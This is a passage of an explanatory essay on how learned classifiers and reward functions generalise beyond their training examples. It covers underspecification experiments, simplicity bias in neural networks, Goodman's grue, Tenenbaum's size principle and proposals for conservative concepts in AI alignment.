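# What we want from how learned classifiers and reward functions generalise beyond their examples

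## Why do examples not settle how a system generalises?

In machine learning, engineers fit a system to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Generalisation is what the system does with cases outside those examples. This is the part engineers care about, since they already know the right answers to the examples.

A classifier is a learned system that gives each case a label, such as whether an email is spam or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A reward function gives each state of the world, or each outcome, a score, which an agent (a program that chooses actions) tries to make as high as possible. Engineers can write a reward function by hand or fit one to people's judgements of which outcomes are better. For a classifier or a learned reward function, a training example is a single case together with its correct label or score.

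Any finite set of training examples fits more than one rule. A candidate rule is any rule, concept or reward function that fits all the examples. Candidate rules give the same answers on the examples but can give different answers on any other case. A case where their answers differ is underdetermined. Many underdetermined cases, such as photographs from a new type of camera or patients in another country, are out of distribution, which means they are unlike the cases the training examples came from.

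### Four rules for seven numbers

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives a small example in its article *Conservative concept boundary*. One person has a category of numbers in mind, and another asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to it. The answers are yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit all seven answers, and checking three numbers outside the list is enough to distinguish the rules.

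| Candidate rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

All four rules fit all seven examples, so the preference most readers will have for one of them comes from assumptions they already held. Assigning a probability to each rule also requires an assumption about how the person chose the numbers. The rules disagree more about numbers further from the list. For example, the first rule includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, while the other three exclude both.

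### The tank classifier

A well-known machine learning story, which is probably not true, illustrates the same problem. In it, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers photographed a forest with and without tanks, trained the network on half of the pictures, and tested it on the other half. It labelled every one correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Somebody eventually noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

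*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects versions of the story back to the early 1990s, found no primary source for it. The versions contradict one another about how the photographs with tanks differed from those without. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under clouds; in others, the difference was the time of day or the way a laboratory developed two rolls of film. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who printed one of the earliest versions in 1992, already called it a legend. A real project of the 1960s did look for tanks in aerial photographs, but its preprocessing removed overall brightness from the images, and one of its researchers recalled that the method worked well. The investigation tentatively traces the legend to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference.

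The story is still useful as a parable. The rules "contains a tank" and "taken under cloud" both fit those photographs. Testing on the second half of the pictures could not distinguish between the rules, because those pictures were taken on the same two days as the first half.

### Networks that differ only by chance

Evidence comes from a large experiment by a team mostly at Google, reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The team repeated ordinary training procedures while changing something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed. This is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting values. They first checked that the resulting networks scored alike on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the engineers had set aside before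 training. They then stress-tested all the networks on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some way that matters in use.

The main vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on clean images only weakly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

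D'Amour and colleagues also found that two copies gave different labels to the same image 16% of the time on ImageNet and 51% of the time on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. But the copies were right on only about a quarter of ObjectNet, and two networks that are mostly wrong will often make different mistakes even if they follow much the same rules. So they also tested whether the copies' overall accuracy differed by more than randomly scattered errors would produce. It did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20). Some copies were therefore better than others on the new photographs, and the ordinary test would not have shown this.

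An earlier language experiment shows the competing rules more clearly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a classifier built on the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% points to a consistent rule, which is to treat a sentence as implied whenever all its words appear in the other one. That rule works well enough on ordinary text that training did not eliminate it.

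D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the more familiar problem of misleading training data from the problem of data that fit several rules equally well. Their example of the first is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the rule that scored best on data from the training source was bound to use them, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. When copies score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, a better rule may well have been available with no loss of accuracy, but the training procedure had no way to select it.

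These experiments are old, and the low accuracies in them are out of date. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of harder image distortions, reports that the best vision models now match or beat people on them, probably in part by using cues such as background pixels. But higher accuracy does not by itself make retrained copies agree, and a measurement from September 2026 found the same pattern in a current type of system. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-transcription model six times from identical starting weights. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The copy with the best score on LibriSpeech was the worst on Common Voice. Six runs of one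 model are not many, but noise is unlikely to explain the contrast.

It also fits what is known about luck in training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With long training, the quarter of the runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. So when the test images come from the same source as the training images, a run that scores unusually well does so mostly because of which images were in the test. Jordan found real differences between runs when the test images came from a different source.

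Learned reward functions behave the same way. Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had similar accuracy on comparisons like those in their training data but diverged on others. Models with different pretraining (the earlier, general phase of training) agreed least about how to rank answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models used the same frozen language model and preference data, and differed only in the final component that outputs the score. They still gave widely varying scores to the same answers.

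### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more examples helps to identify the intended rule only if the remaining candidate rules disagree about them. In the number game, a million further even numbers, each correctly labelled no, would rule out none of the four rules, because all four exclude every even number. A single label for 9 would rule out at least one, because the rules disagree about 9.

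D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which different parameter values fit the same early data but produce very different forecasts. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns: $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and $D$, the average number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. If the case counts show a growth rate of 0.3 per day, then $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ fits, since $1.3 - 1 = 0.3$, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$, since $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. The model predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

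Better counts from those early weeks, or counts from more towns at the same stage, would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3. They would not help choose between the two forecasts, because early growth depends only on the difference between the two unknowns. To choose between them, epidemiologists use a different kind of information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

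The same problem arises with photographs. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe a collection in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. Either the object or the background is enough to predict the label. More photographs from the same source repeat this pairing, but a few photographs of birds in streets would break it.

The speech experiment supports this, though it leaves some questions open. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the amount of clean audiobook speech from 100 to 460 hours, the spread between seeds in their measure of unequal treatment of speaker groups became 1.37 times as large. Adding a different, harder part of the collection, which brought the total to 960 hours, reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. They could not establish statistically how much of the reduction came from variety and how much from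 quantity.

### Why some preference is unavoidable

A learner with no preference among candidate rules would avoid the problem, but it would learn nothing about new cases. Suppose seven of the whole numbers from 1 to 30 have labels. Every way of labelling the other 23 is a rule that fits, so there are $2^{23}$, or 8,388,608, such rules, and exactly half of them include 9. If the person then answers yes for 7, that removes half of the rules, but exactly half of the remaining 4,194,304 still include 9. The same happens with every further answer until someone asks about 9 itself.

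This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every possible labelling is equally likely, so all learning methods have the same expected performance on cases they have not seen. A learner that beats guessing does so because it favours some rules over others, and that preference happens to suit the world. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias.

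*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the no-free-lunch theorems matter rather little in practice, because the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and neural networks have a preference that suits them. That seems a fair reply to anyone who takes the theorems to rule out general-purpose learning. But it still relies on a preference, which may not pick the intended rule in a particular case. Teney and colleagues point out that a bird classifier should prioritise shape over colour and texture, while the opposite could be sensible for traffic signs. Asking for the "natural" rule doesn't solve the problem, since what counts as natural depends on the terms used to describe the cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" illustrates this.

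Every learned system has some preference among candidate rules, whether its designers chose it or left it to the network's architecture and the random seed. A desideratum is a property we want the generalisation to have, whether or not any system can fully achieve it. Simplicity is a preference for rules that have a short description in some stated language. Conservatism is a preference for rules that count few things as positive or, in an agent, for actions that stay close to what the examples cover. Ambiguity sensitivity means noticing when plausible rules disagree and treating those cases differently. Continuity means that a concept or reward function carries over sensibly when the system's picture of the world changes.

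## What does a preference for simplicity achieve?

The usual advice for choosing among candidate rules is to take the simplest one that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. To apply it mechanically, researchers measure simplicity as description length, the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write the rule in some fixed language.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a compact definition. A description language assigns each rule $f$ a length $\ell(f)$, and the lengths must satisfy

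$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1.$$

This condition stops a language from having short descriptions for everything. Each rule of $k$ bits or fewer adds at least $2^{-k}$ to the sum, so there can be at most $2^k$ such rules, or about a thousand rules of up to 10 bits and about a million of up to 20.

The simplicity prior gives each rule $f$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(f)}$ before any examples arrive, so every extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight. The learner then discards the rules that contradict an example and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

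### What the prior secures

In the number game, the rule "all odd numbers" has variants that each make an exception for one number from 1 to 1,024. Naming that number takes 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If marking it as an exception takes 2 more, each variant has 1/4,096 of the plain rule's weight. The seven answers rule out exceptions at the numbers they cover, which leaves 1,017 variants. If these are the only rules considered, the probability that 9 is an exception is 1 in 5,113 (that is, 4,096 + 1,017). For a learner that treats all labellings as equally likely, that probability stays at one half, however many answers it gets about other numbers.

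The learner still assigns a probability of about 20% to there being an exception somewhere, but no particular number is likely to be an exception, so it can predict each new case confidently.

There is also a general guarantee. Suppose the examples are a random sample from some source, and a rule of at most $k$ bits fits all $m$ of them. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases from that source would fit $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $2^k$ rules this short, so the probability that any bad one survives is at most $2^k e^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ gives

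$$\epsilon = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 examples, a 100-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 7.4%, with 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). For a 1,000-bit rule, the bound is 70%, which is too high to be useful.

This guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it does not apply out of distribution. The proof also does not depend on what the descriptions mean, so it works for any language, however bizarre, that was fixed before anyone saw the examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that theorems of this kind do not show that simple rules are better in themselves. The bounds are tight only when the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem.

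### Simple in which language?

Goodman's word "grue", from 1955, shows how much the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be blue.

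Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words are basic. In English, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word that needs a date: an object is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Goodman preferred "green" because people have a long record of using it in successful predictions, and no such record for "grue". That may well be a good reason, but it doesn't depend on the length of the definition.

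*Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives an example in which the simplicity of a rule depends on the features used to describe the cases. It starts with three yes-or-no features, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and defines three others, $a = x \oplus y \oplus z$, $b = x \oplus y$ and $c = y \oplus z$, where $\oplus$ means that an odd number of the features it joins are true. Either set of features completely describes the same eight cases. The rule $x \oplus y \oplus z$ needs a large decision tree in the first set but is just $a$ in the second, while $a \oplus b \oplus c$ is awkward in the second set but is just $y$ in the first.

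The choice of variables can reverse a learner's predictions. Suppose two learners see the four labelled cases below, and each picks the shortest rule that fits. One describes the cases with $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the other with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

| $x\,y\,z$ | $a\,b\,c$ | Label | Rule "$x$" | Rule "$a$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | no | no | no |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | yes | yes | yes |
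| 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 | unknown | no | yes |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 | unknown | no | yes |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | unknown | yes | no |
| 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 | unknown | yes | no |

The first learner chooses "$x$" and the second chooses "$a$", because each is the only single feature in that learner's vocabulary that fits the examples. The learners have the same examples and the same policy, but they disagree about every remaining case.

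*Limitations* treats this as a minor problem, because human languages evolved to be useful and engineers usually represent data in a way that makes simple rules work. For example, some learning algorithms do well when an image is a grid of pixels, but may fail on a format designed to sharpen the picture gradually as it downloads. This is a reasonable reply for familiar tasks, but it means that good generalisation is partly due to the choice of representation.

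It also means that we learn little from hearing that a system prefers simple rules until we know which language the rules are described in. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so every predictor is biased towards simplicity in some sense.

### Why the invariance theorem does not settle it

One might hope to escape the problem by using a general-purpose programming language, which can express any rule a computer can follow. The length of the shortest program for a rule is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$. The invariance theorem states that for any two such languages, $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that for every rule $f$

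$$|K_U(f) - K_V(f)| \le c_{UV}.$$

The proof is that a program from $V$ can run in $U$ with a translator in front of it. The translator's length is the same for every program, so the shortest program in $U$ is at most that much longer than the shortest one in $V$. The same argument works in the other direction.

A constant of 100 bits hardly matters when descriptions run to a million bits, but it can matter a great deal when rules are short. If the "green" rule takes 20 bits in one language and the "grue" rule takes 50, the prior favours "green" by $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. With a constant of 100 bits, the theorem allows another language in which the lengths are swapped and the prior favours "grue" by the same factor. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so a handful of examples cannot outweigh a difference of this size.

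Solomonoff induction, the theory of ideal prediction, favours hypotheses with short programs, so its measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this the theory's main limitation. With finite data, one can choose a language to match any measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, is also uncomputable, so experimenters have to use a substitute.

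### What neural networks favour

Engineers don't normally write down a description language for a neural network. The network's preferences come from its architecture and training, and researchers have to discover them by experiment.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Such functions have 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ of them, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The team gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and checking how far Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten it.

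The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is this measure of complexity. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the preference for simple functions in terms of parameter space. A simple function occupies exponentially more of that space than a complex one, so even a random search would need few tries to find parameters that fit a simple target.

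To test whether this bias helps networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by making the random starting weights larger. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any set of 64 labels, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

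Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough because there are so many complex functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern for two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger bias would help.

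*Solomonoff induction* cautions that none of this makes the bias objectively correct, because it still has to match the problem. That seems right, but the experiment is still informative, because the team chose the compression measure independently of the network and could have found no relation between the measure and the network's bias.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme this preference can be. They stacked pairs of small images, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network given only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard image networks trained on the stacked images all reached 100%, but they used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with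 one from the other class did not change their output, including their confidence.

The team also built artificial data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. When the data had one simple feature and 249 more complex ones, each perfectly predictive, the network relied only on the simple one. When the simple feature was only 95% predictive and each complex feature was still perfect, the networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. So the bias towards simplicity can lower accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data.

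These networks are old and the data sets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used constructed data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They give a rigorous account of simplicity bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues the opposite of Occam's razor for hard problems. If a task took evolution millions of years and has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that appears to work is probably exploiting an accident of the data. The paper therefore uses a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts, and treats any part of the task that the network can solve, but should be too small to solve, as suspect.

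A preference for simplicity can also be a poor fit for a task that contains no shortcut. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied this preference by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The team instead learned a curve for each task by repeatedly training a network with the current curve, testing it on held-out data, and adjusting the curve to improve the result.

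Learning the activation function gained almost nothing for image classification, and when the search started from ReLU it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. ReLU and its relatives seem to suit that task very well, perhaps because researchers developed them largely by trial and error on images. But the learned curves gave clear improvements when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. On 16 spreadsheet-style data sets, they closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. The improvements went with more complex functions, although some of the spreadsheet tasks did best with simple ones.

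The largest difference came from 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A single curve learned for all the tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Addition with a remainder has a very short description in ordinary arithmetic. But Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a line between two examples, so they count its repeating pattern as complex. This is the language problem in a working system, since a rule that is simple in arithmetic was complicated for a ReLU network. The experiments used small, plain networks, and the sizes of these gains may not carry over to larger systems.

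Researchers who study simplicity bias do not share a measure of it. The three main experiments here measured simplicity by compressed length, the number of straight pieces in a boundary, and variation along a line. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes another measure, based on frequencies, because many earlier ones worked only on carefully controlled data.

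### Rules or resemblance?

A short rule usually mentions few features. Psychologists contrast generalising from such a rule with exemplar-based generalisation, in which people classify a new case by its overall resemblance to cases they remember. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted an experiment from psychology to test which way neural networks generalise.

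Suppose green objects are "daxes", purple objects are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", then has to label a green circle. Rule-based and exemplar-based learners should both answer "dax", because the circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. If the learner also sees a purple circle labelled "fep", a rule-based learner has no reason to change its answer, because the colour rule already fits the new example. An exemplar-based learner now has to guess, because the green circle has the colour of a dax and the shape of a fep. The fall in accuracy after the third example therefore measures how much a learner relies on resemblance.

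The team ran this test on film reviews, with sentiment in the role of colour and the word "film" in the role of shape. A small language network classified the held-out reviews containing "film" with 84% accuracy when it had never seen the word. Accuracy fell to 30.1% when training also included reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained the word. Some of this fall has another explanation, which is that the word was easier for the network to learn than the sentiment. When both predicted the label equally well in training, the network's predictions mostly followed the word.

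Photographs of celebrities allowed a better comparison, since the team could test six pairs of features and adjust for how easy each was to learn. Accuracy still fell. When networks trained to recognise men were tested on photographs of blond men, they scored 75% if their training data contained no blond women and 60% if it contained some. When the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy on blond men was 68% without non-blond men in the training data and 50% with them.

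In both cases, the extra photographs were correctly labelled and the old rule could have fitted them without any change, so these networks evidently did not favour the rule with the fewest features. This need not contradict Shah and colleagues, whose data contained one feature much easier to learn than the others. When several features are about equally easy, a network may well combine them, and the result can be simple for the network to represent even if it takes longer to state in words. The shorter rule is not always preferable, either. Dasgupta and colleagues note that rule-based learners can overgeneralise when the world contains many rare types of case that need separate treatment.

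### What the simplest rule leaves out

Suppose a classifier has to judge whether water is safe to drink. In its training data, all the cloudy samples are unsafe, all the clear ones are safe, and none of the samples contains lead. The rules "clear water is safe" and "clear water without lead is safe" both fit this data, but the second takes longer to describe. If the extra condition takes 12 bits, the simplicity prior gives the longer rule 1/4,096 of the weight of the shorter one. A learner choosing between the two will confidently classify clear water containing lead as safe.

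The condition about lead, like the arbitrary exception at 9, adds bits that the examples do not require, so a simplicity prior rules out both. The simplest rule that separates the examples therefore leaves out every feature that was the same in all of them, however much that feature matters. The knowledge that lead is dangerous has to come from something other than the examples and the simplicity prior. Teney and colleagues argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that neither larger networks nor larger data sets can supply such task-specific knowledge by themselves.

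We could list the features that stayed constant in training and treat any change in them as a warning, but this list also depends on the vocabulary. In the four labelled rows of the table above, $x$, $y$ and $z$ each take both values, so a check in those terms would give no warning. In the other vocabulary, $c$ is 0 in all four labelled rows and 1 in the other four, so the check would flag each of those four.

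## What does it mean for a learned concept to be conservative?

Engineers cannot list in advance every condition, such as the one about lead, that the simplest rule will leave out. A conservative concept is meant to protect against the conditions they miss, because it includes few things that do not resemble the positive examples.

The standard example uses burritos. *Ambiguity Detection*, by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, begins with a version of it. Someone shows a system five burritos and wants a rule that includes all five, excludes everything that is not a burrito, and covers as little else as possible. The rule must still include a sixth burrito that differs from the others at the molecular level.

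Suppose the simplest rule that separates the examples is "a filled tortilla", which includes a burrito laced with botulinum toxin. An engineer could add that burrito as a negative example, but the new rule might still include one laced with ricin, and there are many other poisons. The five positive examples contain none of these poisons, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude poisoned burritos without anyone listing the poisons.

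Adding more ordinary examples may not be enough. *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes a system with superhuman engineering ability that has been shown millions of good burritos as positive examples, and millions of bad burritos and other objects as negative ones. The paper predicts disaster if the system then builds things that are more like the positive examples than the negative ones, because the examples cannot cover most of what such a system could make.

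### Neither as simple nor as small as possible

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses screwdrivers to show that a conservative concept must be neither too broad nor too narrow. An engineer gives a system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asks it to make a screwdriver, wanting a new and fairly average one. The simplest concept that fits the scans may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, and the system may make one because it is cheaper. The smallest concept that fits is a list of the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it could not make anything that this concept counts as a screwdriver.

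The obvious methods don't reliably produce a conservative concept. If a system makes whatever its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver, it will tend to make odd objects that the training data didn't cover. Engineers can label some of these as negative and retrain the classifier, but there are usually others. Another method is to train a second system to tell new objects from the examples, and to accept only objects it can't tell apart from them. Taylor and colleagues point out that this can be too strict. If the factory lacks the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the second system can always identify the new ones.

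### The size principle

There is a way to get some conservatism from probability alone. Suppose someone draws $n$ examples at random from a concept that covers $|h|$ cases. Each case has a chance of $1/|h|$ of being the next example, so the probability of seeing the examples $X$ if rule $h$ is correct is

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

when the rule includes all the examples, and zero otherwise. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), calls the resulting preference for smaller rules the size principle. The preference grows exponentially with the number of examples.

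In the number game, the positive examples were 3, 5, 13 and 19. Suppose only the numbers from 1 to 100 are possible. Nine of the 50 odd numbers in that range lie between 3 and 19, inclusive. If the category were all the odd numbers, four random draws would all be among those nine only about once in 950 times, but they always would be if the category were just those nine numbers.

This evidence can outweigh a preference for simplicity. In the table below, we assume for illustration that the four rules take 4, 10, 12 and 20 bits to describe. We calculate each rule's probability after the examples by multiplying its prior weight by $(1/|h|)^4$ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The last column leaves out the size principle, so its probabilities depend only on the prior weights.

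| Candidate rule | Size | Prior weight | With the size principle | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | $2^{-4}$ | 3.8% | 98.1% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | $2^{-10}$ | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | $2^{-12}$ | 38.5% | 0.4% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | $2^{-20}$ | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

The probability that a new number belongs to the category is the sum of the probabilities of all the rules that include it. With the size principle, this is 98.6% for 7, 60.1% for 9 and 3.8% for 21. Without it, the probability for 21 is 98.1%. So the size principle makes the probability for 21 low while leaving it high for 7, without anyone having to specify how cautious the learner should be.

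But the size principle depends on the learner's sampling assumption, which is how it thinks its examples were chosen. In the original number game, the person asking chose the numbers, so a yes for 3 shows that 3 belongs to the category but not how large the category is. The last column is the right one for that game. Psychologists call random draws from the concept strong sampling, and draws made without regard to the concept weak sampling.

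A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling will generalise too narrowly. If the person giving examples finds small numbers easier to think of, the learner will mistakenly infer that the concept stops at 19.

The size principle does not usually favour a bare list of the examples, because the list has a long description, but it can when the evidence is strong enough. If ten random draws produced only 3, 5, 13 and 19, the list would become the most probable of the four rules, at 44%. That seems reasonable, since ten draws from the primes between 3 and 19 would miss 7, 11 and 17 only about once in 270 times.

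### Do people generalise this way?

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on eight people. They saw one or four random examples of a concept and rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and nearly everything else close to 0, although the examples are also all even. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave ratings below one half to numbers more than two or three outside the range of the examples.

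The size principle can explain these differences. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example therefore favours the powers of two by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit many overlapping ranges of similar size, so no single range is much more probable than the others. Averaging over these ranges gives ratings that fall gradually with distance from the examples.

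Tenenbaum's full model matched the ratings with a squared correlation of 0.91. Without the size principle, this fell to 0.74. A version that always used the smallest rule consistent with the examples scored 0.47, and Tenenbaum describes it as too conservative except when one rule is much more probable than the rest. The full model also did best in a word-learning experiment. People in that experiment who saw three dalmatians with the same invented name took the word to mean dalmatians, not dogs in general.

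Later evidence for the size principle is weaker. *Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) collected 272,700 answers from 606 online workers. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared several models with the answers to 255 sets of numbers from this collection, scoring the mismatch from 0 to 1. The full model scored 0.36 with standard settings, and 0.30 after its preference for mathematical rules over ranges was adjusted. A version without the size principle scored 0.33, so removing the principle did no obvious harm. This may be partly because some of the sets contained just one number, where the size principle has least effect. By contrast, using only the most probable rule, instead of averaging over rules, raised the mismatch to 0.60.

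The sampling assumption also affects how people generalise, though less than the theory suggests. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often, but not consistently, when the task made strong sampling explicit. Psychologists disagree about whether more examples make people extend a concept less far. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that leading models of generalisation predict this, while leading models of categorisation predict the opposite.

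Large language models have generalised both too narrowly and too broadly on this task. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, rarely went beyond the number it had seen when given a single example. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which newer models generalised much further than people. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

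Wu and colleagues looked for cases of strong disagreement, so this one is not typical, but it is still a useful comparison. Suppose the only candidate rules are "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 15 to 39", with prior weights of $2^{-4}$ and $2^{-10}$ as before. The size principle then gives 41 a probability of about 53%, which justifies neither a confident yes nor a confident no.

### A penalty on volume

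In *Ambiguity Detection*, Turner proposes training classifiers to be conservative. An ordinary classifier for cats and dogs labels every possible image as one or the other, even random static. Turner wants a classifier that labels nearly all possible images "unknown" and uses "cat" only for a small region around the cat examples.

Training normally minimises a loss, which is a score for errors on the examples, often with a penalty for complexity. Turner adds a penalty for volume:

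$$\text{total loss} = \text{errors} + \text{complexity} + g(V)$$

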